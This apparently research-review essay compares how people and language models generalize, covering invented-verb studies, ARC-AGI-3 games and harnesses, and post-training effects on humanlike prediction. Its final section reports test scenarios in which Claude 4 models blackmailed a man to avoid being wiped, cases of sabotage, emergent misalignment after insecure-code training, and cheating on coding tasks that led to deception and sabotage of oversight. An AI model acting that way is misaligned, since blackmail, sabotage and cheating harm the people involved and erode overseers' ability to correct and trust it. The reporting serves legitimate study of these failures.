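Experiments in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* suggest why some new words are harder for models than others. Michael Wilson and Robert Frank taught people and models the invented verb "blorked" using only active sentences, such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___." People learned by filling in the blanks with nouns and finding out whether they were right, while the models learned through changes to their weights. The test also included passive sentences, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___," in which the nouns have to switch positions.

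In one version, only white things could blork and only red things could be blorked, a pattern that fits no English verb. The 40 people in that experiment did about as well on passive sentences as on active ones, but every model did worse on the passive ones. The same happened when buildings blorked vehicles, a pattern that fits a few uncommon verbs such as "shelter."

Wilson and Frank then used sentences in which people "blorked" drinks. BERT now did about as well on passive sentences as on active ones, and Llama 3.2 1B did better on the passive ones, though GPT-2 and some other models still did worse on them. The successful models had presumably come to treat "blorked" like "drank" or "sipped," and used it in the passive because those verbs appear in the passive.

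This is close to the opposite of Schröder and colleagues' prediction that models generalize by wording rather than meaning. People used the form of the sentence alone, while the models needed a verb with a similar meaning to copy. However, the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and Wilson and Frank didn't try explaining the verb in a prompt. A current model might easily manage the passive that way. They also excluded 38 of the 118 people they tested, many for not learning the active sentences well enough, so their result applies only to people who had learned the verb.

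### Why a larger vocabulary can help

Whether a network learns a general rule also depends on its training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the patterns ABA and ABB. Each network saw one complete pattern and then had to finish another. After "cat dog dog, pen cup," for example, the answer is "cup."

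In some of the training data, each word always had the same role. "Cat" might appear only as A and "dog" only as B. A network could then use a shortcut and label any sequence with "cat" in third place as ABA. To detect this, Li and Webb swapped the roles in the test. "Dog cat cat" is ABB, but a network using the shortcut would label it ABA because the third word is "cat."

With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained on these fixed roles did almost perfectly on familiar inputs but failed when the roles were swapped. With much larger vocabularies, they passed both tests. The shortcut still fitted every training example, but it was probably harder to learn because the network would have had to memorize the role of every word, while the general rule stayed the same. So varied data can help even when the wrong rule fits every example.

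Li and Webb also tested networks trained without fixed roles. They took the average internal activity that distinguished ABA from ABB and swapped one pattern's activity for the other's while the network was running. If the network used a general representation of the pattern, its answer should change to fit the other pattern. With 100 words and two patterns, the swap changed the answer this way only 5% of the time when the network first became accurate. It worked nearly every time with 500 or more words, and 95% of the time with 100 words and ten patterns. Networks with small vocabularies also developed the general representation, but only after much longer training.

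A larger network wasn't always better. With a vocabulary of 50 words, a network with 86 million parameters first found a solution based on word statistics and learned the general solution much later. A network with about half a million parameters learned the general solution directly, perhaps because it was too small to learn the statistical one.

The kind of network mattered little. Even a simple network without attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, learned the general rule when its training data were varied enough. This further weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's case, because nobody had built symbols into these networks or trained them to imitate people's answers. The importance of varied data may also help explain why networks had trouble with "jump." SCAN has only three other verbs that work the same way, so a network could learn each one separately without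 learning a general rule for verbs.

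## Problems no model can have seen before

Invented words such as "dax" keep a test's answers out of training data only until someone publishes the test. Later models may train on the published items, so test makers also keep some items private, write new ones for each study, or invent whole games and give players no instructions.

In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) used people's answers to make new problems. They asked people how to reach goals such as cleaning dirty dishes or getting a sofa onto a roof, and asked them to explain odd events. A second group got the same problems but couldn't use the most common noun in the first group's answers. A third group couldn't use any of the nouns, so someone might have to get the dishes clean without mentioning soap, water or a sponge. OpenAI's GPT-3 attempted all three versions, and 393 people rated the answers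 without knowing which came from a person. People did better on every version, and the restrictions lowered GPT-3's ratings more than people's. Many altered-task experiments didn't compare how much people's and models' performance fell, as this one did, but GPT-3 is many generations old.

### Grid puzzles and the limits of secrecy

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids in which one rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and official scoring uses puzzles that developers can't see. The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of them, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By 2024 the best score was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people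 about ten times as long. The winning score on its private puzzles was 24% that year and 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

Training could still prepare models for the puzzles, even though they were secret. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta. Those are the colors ARC uses, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which color each number stood for, so the training data had probably included plenty of ARC material. A developer can also have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. So a puzzle can be new to a model even if the model has trained on thousands much like it, just as the test languages were new to Lake and Baroni's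 network.

### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. Only 25 are public. The foundation uses 55 private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and share few rules with the public ones.

The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of colored squares. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and nothing happens until they act. Nobody tells them what the objects are, what the controls do or how to win. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules of one public game, in which the player has to discover that gravity can pull upward and that clicking a green support removes it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects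 persist, that things fall and that some objects pursue goals. Later levels add rules or combine earlier ones.

To set the human baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and a game qualified only if at least two people finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game, though many attempts failed. People finished the public games in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%, according to the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried the game with the green supports did.

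The score depends on how few actions a player needs:

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

Here $a_l$ is the number of actions the player takes on level $l$, and $h_l$ is the median number among people who completed that level. $S_l$ is the score for the level, which is zero if the player doesn't finish it, and $E$ is the score for a game with $n$ levels. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the median. A player who needs twice as many actions as the median scores 25% on that level, and one who needs ten times as many scores 1%. In a six-level game, a player who matches the median on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%.

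Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score. The baseline is also higher than the average person's performance, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best model at the test's release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Two newer models did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 of their runs. Most often, a model identified what a key did but never worked out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it didn't combine the two to copy the target picture. Models also treated new games as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves on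 those games' rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what a click did, then applied the same wrong theory to the second level and got stuck.

The table shows how quickly scores on the private games rose.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
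| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

Two other November models came close, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. Smaller models were far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on those of ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Doing well on the puzzles is therefore a poor predictor of doing well on the games.

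*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

### What the model can remember

A harness is the software around a model in a test. It controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the rules of ARC-AGI-3 leave these choices open. One harness might show the model a picture, and another a grid of symbols or a list of objects.

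The standard harness gives every model the same simple setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this held its models back. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A person in this position would forget why they had made each move and have to work out the game again from their notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

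The provider adapter does the same for Astra. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none," Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's score.

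The adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, who could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Unlike some harnesses, it also contains no advice about the games. A harness from Duke University, developed on three public games, raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a version of another game but left it at zero on a different one. A score like that partly measures the ingenuity of the people who built the harness.

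The form of the games also mattered. *DiG-bench* (2026) adapted five public games to use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, finished every level of all five. The text versions couldn't reproduce all the spatial logic, so they may have been easier. But the result is a reason not to treat the spring scores as proof that those models couldn't learn unfamiliar rules.

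### New games of a familiar kind

Claude Opus 5 was the first leading Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. The company hasn't explained the model's improvement on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that improvement with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less. In a Witness game with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

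Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on a particular kind of game. Greg Kamradt, who worked on ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that the older model also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Tests on several unfamiliar games would settle the question better than a test on one.

Astra's results show that a model can learn the rules of new games quickly and use them efficiently. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle a kind of problem that nobody had a reason to practice. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

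### How people and models play

Astra's efficiency is one way it differs from people. A typical successful tester would need fewer actions than the median on about half the levels, but Astra did so on 96%. However, an action count can't show how a player worked out the rules.

Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games, and analyzed 144 completed runs. They compared these with 119 successful runs by Claude and GPT models in three harnesses. VISTA stores what the model has seen, Schema has the model write a program that simulates the game, and OPINE-World combines hypothesis testing with such a program.

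People drew analogies from outside the game in 25.7% of their runs, and models did so in 21.8%. One person took an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, then rejected the idea when it didn't work. One model compared a game to peg solitaire. Since people also make such comparisons, the earlier models' frequent references to Tetris don't by themselves show that they behave differently from people. The relevant test is whether a player gives up an analogy that fails.

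The rules people stated were often less precise than the models'. Half of people's runs included a description that left out details such as timing or distance, compared with 14.3% of the models' runs. In a maze game with enemies, one person said that an enemy followed the player's path, but not how far behind. The person planned to lead it on a detour. A Claude model recorded another enemy's patrol as five row numbers and a round trip of eight moves. Astra, which ARC Prize allowed to run code on the same game, wrote separate programs for the maze, the combat and the patrols, and another to check its predictions against the results.

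Astra's notes were similarly exact in the standard harness, where it could not run code. One entry read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west," where P was its position and "empty" meant it was carrying nothing. This looks quite unlike the way people talk through a game, but the conditions also differed. Astra had to depend on its notes and, like other models, received the grid as text, while people saw a picture and had no scratch pad. Some people might also write coordinates if they had to read the screen as numbers and knew they would soon forget anything they didn't write down.

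Exploration differed too. The table covers only actions meant to gather information.

| Reason for the action | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what happens, with no hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Several of these at once | 0.1% | 35.5% |

People seem more willing than models to try something just to see what it does. The size of this difference is uncertain because many of the models' mixed actions (last row) may have included some open exploration. Models also had more definite ideas than people about how to win. When they didn't know the goal, models named at least one possible goal on 79 of 83 occasions, while people did so on 36 of 57.

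The error counts are harder to compare. Liu and colleagues found 593 false conclusions about the rules in the models' runs and 15 in people's. Much of this gap may exist because models write out their reasoning in detail, so readers can catch more of their mistakes. Both groups later corrected about three-quarters of those errors and recovered from roughly nine in ten failed plans. People made 136 slips, such as clicking just outside a button, and the models made 7.

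These comparisons include only successful players, and the researchers told people to explain their thinking in detail rather than finish quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol also did much of the labeling, though its labels held up well when people checked a sample. There is even less evidence about how Astra thinks. In the standard harness, it finished 12 of the 25 public games, and its public records showed that it had recognized 77.5% of the rules. With the adapter, it finished all 25, but its public records showed that it had recognized only 41.2%. It presumably understood many more, since it won, but the adapter hides its reasoning.

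### Patterns of answers in 258 experiments

Researchers can test whether models respond as people do by comparing the two groups' answers question by question instead of counting correct ones. *CogBattery* and *SimBench* do this for particular sets of tasks, and *CogGym*, the source of the number-game example, does it on a larger scale. It covers 258 experiments from 100 papers on everyday reasoning, such as judging what others believe, what caused an event, who deserves blame and how objects will move. Many of the questions have no correct answer. *CogGym* tests 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, so Astra is not among them.

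They measured fit by R², the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's, so the highest possible score is 1. They also compared random halves of the participants with each other to see how high a score could reasonably be.

| Material | Best model | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Over the same two years, models improved much faster on tests of math, coding and science. Among models whose weights anyone can download, larger ones fit people's answers better. But newer models didn't clearly fit them better than older models of the same size, on text or images.

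Noise in the human data doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people, the new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models also didn't match the variation in people's answers. A model asked the same question repeatedly gave nearly the same answer each time, so the researchers asked models to estimate how people's answers would be distributed. On text, even the best model's estimates were about twice as far from people's answers as the answers from one half of the participants were from those of the other half.

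*CogGym* found no sign that models diverge from people because they reason better, although that is a large part of the difference on ARC-AGI-3. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%. Gemini's answers were more like people's in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Eleven experiments are too few to rule out better reasoning as an explanation, particularly for stronger models.

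Unlike the private ARC games, *CogGym*'s experiments come from published papers, which models may have seen. When the researchers showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the materials and asked for the paper's title, it was right for 29 of 175. Its answers didn't match people's significantly better when its guess was closer to the real title. This is reassuring, but a model could have learned from a paper's results without being able to name it. More fundamentally, *CogGym* can't yet run tasks in which each screen depends on the player's last action, so it can't compare how people and models explore an unfamiliar game.

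## Whether further training moves models toward or away from people

In *CogGym*, newer models didn't clearly fit people's answers better than older ones of the same size. Pretraining may have gotten better at capturing how people respond while post-training moved models further from people, so the two changes canceled out. Researchers can separate these effects by comparing a base model with the assistant built from it. The comparison is also relevant to Pachocki's worry that some kinds of training weaken what a model has learned from human text.

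### Scoring 26 million human responses

Binz and colleagues made this comparison with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments. It covers 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript records what one person saw and did. In one experiment, people pressed E for real English words and R for anything else. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" and accepted "bloodshed," but wrongly rejected "seaplane."

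The model predicts each of the person's responses from the transcript up to that point. As with Centaur, its penalty is the negative log-likelihood of the actual response, so lower is better. Identifying "seaplane" as a word doesn't help much unless the model also predicts that people sometimes make mistakes.

The group tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained counterpart. The average effect was 0.11 for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to handle images. These are values of Cohen's d, which divides the average change in the penalty by how much the penalties vary:

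$$d = \frac{\text{average penalty after post-training} - \text{average penalty before}}{\text{standard deviation of the penalties}}$$

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, so all three are small. For comparison, Centaur's advantage over plain Llama in the group's 2025 paper was 0.20, which corresponded to a rise from 56% to 64% in the typical probability given to the choice a person made. If penalties varied as much in Psych-201, an effect of 0.11 would lower 56% to about 52%. Nobody would notice this drop in a short conversation, but the effect appeared in every type of experiment. Post-trained models did even worse when the researchers used the models' intended chat format.

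In the Qwen family, base models got better at predicting people with each generation, but the loss from instruction training also grew, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. We would expect this pattern if the two changes had canceled out in *CogGym*, though the evidence comes from one developer's models. Outsiders can't repeat the test on leading commercial models whose base versions are not available.

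The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest this is because base models are models of human language, and training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning.

Pretraining can also move a model away from people. Readers tend to slow down at words they don't expect, so psychologists use a language model's probabilities to predict how long people will spend on each word. Oh and Schuler reported in 2023 that larger models predicted reading times less accurately than smaller ones. One possible reason is that a large model has trained on so much text that it easily predicts a rare name that would surprise most readers. This result is compatible with the improvement on Psych-201 because the models are predicting different things. On Psych-201 the model predicts what a person does, while in the reading studies it predicts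 the text, and researchers use its probabilities to estimate how surprised a reader would be. Binz and colleagues also cite work by Kuribayashi and others in which base models predicted reading times better than instruction-trained ones.

Under the persona selection model, post-training makes one character much more likely than the others, so telling the model whom to imitate might undo the loss. Binz and colleagues tried this by adding a short interview to the prompt, covering the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. It barely helped with individuals, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02, and did no better in experiments on development, where age does affect behavior. Perhaps the details added little because the model could already see the person's earlier responses, which are more informative.

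Details about groups didn't help much either. Hu and colleagues found in *SimBench* that five leading models predicted the answers of particular groups less accurately than those of the whole population, especially when groups were defined by how religious they were. The researchers chose these questions because groups differed a lot on them, so the drop is probably smaller on most questions.

### Less varied answers and different answers

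A model can drift from people by losing the variety in their answers or by shifting the average. Suppose people rate a policy from 1 to 5, with every rating represented and an average of 3. A model that always answers 3 has the right average but no variety. Another model's ratings might vary as much as people's but average 4.

Further training seems to have moved early assistants both toward and away from people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans, scoring each match from 0 to 1. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 for both very conservative and very liberal Americans. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, scored 0.66 for the very conservative and 0.71 for the very liberal.

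A loss of variety would help explain why the match got worse for both groups, and a shift in opinion would explain why it worsened more for conservatives. Text-davinci-003 expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden, for example. Feedback-trained models in general moved toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. But davinci and text-davinci-003 may differ in more than feedback training, so this comparison is rougher than the one on Psych-201.

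A single formula can produce both kinds of drift. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use it to explain why assistants lose variety. When developers train a model for reward while penalizing it for straying from the base model, the ideal result is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward for answer $x$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the base model. Suppose 60% of people give answer A to a puzzle and 40% give answer B, and the base model gives them in exactly these proportions. Let $\beta$ be 0.5. If the reward for A is 1 higher than for B, the odds of A rise by a factor of e² (about 7.4), and its probability becomes 92%. If the reward for B is 1 higher, the probability of A falls to 17%.

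| | Probability of A | Average penalty | People who gave the model's favorite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 0.67 | 60% |
| Reward favors A | 92% | 1.05 | 60% |
| Reward favors B | 17% | 1.14 | 40% |

The penalties in the last two rows are similar, even though the first model only exaggerates the majority's preference and the second reverses it. Reasoning training will tend to reverse the majority's preference whenever most people get a problem wrong, because it rewards the correct answer, which only a minority chose.

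To tell the two apart, Binz and colleagues used the idea in the last column. If post-trained models had only become less random, their most likely answers would match people's at least as often as before. On experiments with a fixed set of choices, they matched less often. So post-training must have changed some of the models' most likely answers, though the check doesn't measure how much of the total loss this explains.

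Hu and colleagues tried to measure the two effects separately in 13 pairs of base and instruction-trained models. Instruction training improved the *SimBench* score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed, but lowered it on those where they were most divided. The benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew. They estimated that, on average, the loss of variety lowered the score by 1.74 points, while other effects, probably including better understanding of the instructions, raised it by 6.46.

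That is a net gain, whereas Psych-201 shows a loss. The difference may come from how the researchers measured the models' answers. Hu and colleagues used the probabilities a base model assigned to each option, but asked an instruction-trained model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each one, because such models predict people much better that way. Binz and colleagues used the probability of the response itself for every model. An assistant may therefore predict people's answers well without tending to give those answers itself. Such predictions are enough for polling, but they don't show what the assistant would do if the decision were its own.

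Even when they stated percentages, the leading models often did worse than an even split at predicting how people would answer questions about manipulating others or believing conspiracy theories. Post-training discourages assistants from expressing such views, and it may also make them underestimate how many people hold them.

### Training on human choices

Post-training can also make a model more humanlike if developers train it on what people do. To make Centaur, Binz and colleagues froze Llama's parameters and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. They trained only the new parameters to predict the human choices in transcripts of experiments, and didn't score the model on the text describing each experiment. The training took about five days on one chip.

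The group found that Centaur's fit to people improved by an average of 0.28 on Psych-201 experiments outside its training, twice the average loss from reasoning training. The standard error is 0.10, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even so, the result shows that post-training does not always make models less humanlike.

Training for reward doesn't necessarily move models away from people either. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) used it to teach small models equations for how people change their minds, for example by giving too little weight to new evidence. The models' errors fell by 26.5% on versions of the equations with settings that weren't in their training. However, the errors were measured against the equations' predictions, not against what real people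 believed.

It is unclear how much Centaur's held-out tasks differed from its training tasks. Psych-201 adds at least five studies of the two-step task, the game with spaceships and alien treasure from Centaur's training. If the held-out tasks include ones this similar, the gain of 0.28 partly reflects generalization to tasks that were only slightly new. *SimBench* is a harder test because much of it consists of survey questions rather than laboratory games. Centaur scored 8.54 on it, better than plain Llama but well below the 16.56 of Llama's ordinary instruction-trained version. Centaur did better at preserving people's disagreements, while the instruction-trained model gained most where people agreed. On Schröder and colleagues' reworded moral scenarios, Centaur did about as well as plain Llama.

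### Predicting the next key press

Centaur might also do well on a new task without understanding it. People often repeat their last choice or alternate between two keys, so a model can guess the next key from the previous ones. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu report that much of Centaur's advantage comes from these patterns. Centaur beat psychologists' specialized models even when the prompt didn't describe the task, but did worse than they did on some tasks without the earlier choices.

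*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. In one, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens by pressing I or J. Liu and Ding either removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer J, or removed everything except the list of keys the person had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when it had only the list of keys.

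The false instructions are a weak test because the rest of the transcript showed a person who sometimes pressed I, so a good predictor should conclude that this person wasn't following them. Even with the instructions removed, a reader could work out much of the task from the descriptions of each tree and the points it earned. The list of keys is more convincing because it leaves nothing to understand. But Centaur did best on every task with the full original text, so it was using more than the keys. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, says that Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider research program.

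The shortcut would work in almost any new experiment in which people press keys repeatedly. A model could therefore improve on held-out tasks by using habits that people show everywhere, rather than by predicting how they would approach the new problem. Binz and colleagues could check this by scoring predictions of only each person's first response, or by hiding earlier responses from the model.

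Evidence conflicts on whether Centaur behaves like people when it makes all the choices itself. On the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines for either one turn or six, the 2025 paper reports that Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 versus 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* reports that Centaur failed to reproduce the task's best-known effect, that people explore more when they have more turns left. It also describes a game in which the better of two machines becomes the worse one halfway through. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the first machine until the end. Plain Llama adapted more like the standard learning model that the researchers used in place of people, although it was worse than Centaur at predicting that model's individual choices.

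Both of these games resemble ones in Centaur's training, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts a person well except on the few turns when the person switches, but on its own it would never switch. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

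*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that Centaur never takes part in an experiment. Centaur reads a story about someone who did and predicts how the story continues, so all 160 experiments are the same task for it. If so, a new experiment is less of a change for Centaur than for a person taking part in it. I find this persuasive as a description of how Centaur learned. It leaves the predictions as useful as before, but makes them poor evidence of what a model would do when it acts for itself, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about the actress.

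### From known tasks to new ones

Psych-201 shows that post-training makes models less humanlike across a wide range of experiments, many of them standard ones that the models have probably read about. It doesn't show how quickly the likeness declines as tasks become less familiar. Suppose a base model's average penalty rises from 0.60 on familiar tasks to 0.70 on new ones, while the penalty for the assistant trained from it rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The assistant is less humanlike on both, but its likeness to people declines no more than the base model's does. If its penalty rose to 0.95 instead, post-training would also have made the likeness decline more on new tasks. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to sort the experiments by how new they are to the model.

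Shapira and colleagues come closest to testing this. They compared 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and a version trained further, on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In bargaining, its median advantage in correlation with people's decisions was larger for models with at least 14 billion parameters (0.36) than for those with fewer than 3 billion (0.22).

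The result reversed for simpler decisions. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, post-trained models also won more comparisons in the first round, 61 to 32, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations, and both may be right. The first is that single-round games are common in textbooks, so post-training may reinforce answers the model has seen many times, whereas a long exchange of offers and threats is different every time. The second is that people play closer to what game theory predicts when a game has only one round, since they have had no chance to build trust or take revenge. If the first explanation is right, post-training makes models less reliably humanlike on unfamiliar inputs. If the second is right, post-training moves models toward what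 theory recommends, and the novelty of the input matters little.

The ultimatum game could help separate the two explanations, familiarity and closeness to theory. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The game is famous and has one round, but many people refuse unfair offers that they should accept according to theory. If familiarity is the right explanation, post-trained models should predict these refusals better than base models. If they do worse, closeness to theory is the better explanation.

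Becoming less like people can make a model safer. Suppose a base model gives a 3% probability to stealing from an unaudited account because about that many people would. With the puzzle's numbers, training that rewards honesty over theft by 1 unit would cut this to about 0.4%. But the formula describes only situations in which the training gave a reward. In other situations, the model might apply the honesty it learned, return to the base model's 3%, or do something we wouldn't expect from either people or the training.

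## Whether trained conduct holds in unfamiliar situations and under pressure

In situations that training didn't cover, a model may fall back on what its base model would have done. Anthropic thinks its Claude 4 models did this in 2025. In one fictional scenario used as a test, the models worked as agents that could use software. They read emails showing that a man was about to have them wiped and was having an affair. They often threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe.

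*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the kind of reasoning that came before such threats. The model wrote that the plan was "an ethical gray area" and "could be considered blackmail," but went ahead because being wiped would end its ability to pursue its goal. It came close to the judgment most people would make and then acted against it. A model could therefore match people's moral ratings of blackmail and still commit it.

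Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless conduct consisted of conversations without tools, so the model had learned how to talk to someone about blackmail but not how to act when it had access to emails containing secrets. They suspect that it treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, whereas few people would become more willing to commit sabotage because someone called them by another name.

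Long tasks, hard goals and new powers can make an input novel even if every word in it is ordinary. After several hundred steps, an agent is mostly reading its own notes, tool output and perhaps messages from other agents, which is very different from a chat with a user. A hard goal may leave no honest way to succeed. An assistant has no reason to invent data for a report when real data is easy to find, so its honesty in that case is weak evidence of what it will do when it can't find any. Access to email lets a model commit blackmail, which it could otherwise only discuss.

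### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Training can also change a model's conduct in situations that the training didn't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

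*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how broad the effect was. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

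*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports similar results from bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-4o on correct answers, another on obviously wrong answers and a third on subtly wrong ones. Only the wrong answers caused broad misconduct, and the subtle errors caused slightly more of it than the obvious ones. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

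Wang and colleagues then rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers. The training only scored the model's own attempts and gave it no bad text to copy, but the model still became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggest that broad misconduct is "easy to specify" because the model already has some internal representation of it.

But narrow training doesn't always have this effect. In another of their experiments, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was slightly incoherent after training or already slightly misaligned before it. The most dramatic results therefore come from artificial data in which every answer is bad, unlike most of the data developers train on.

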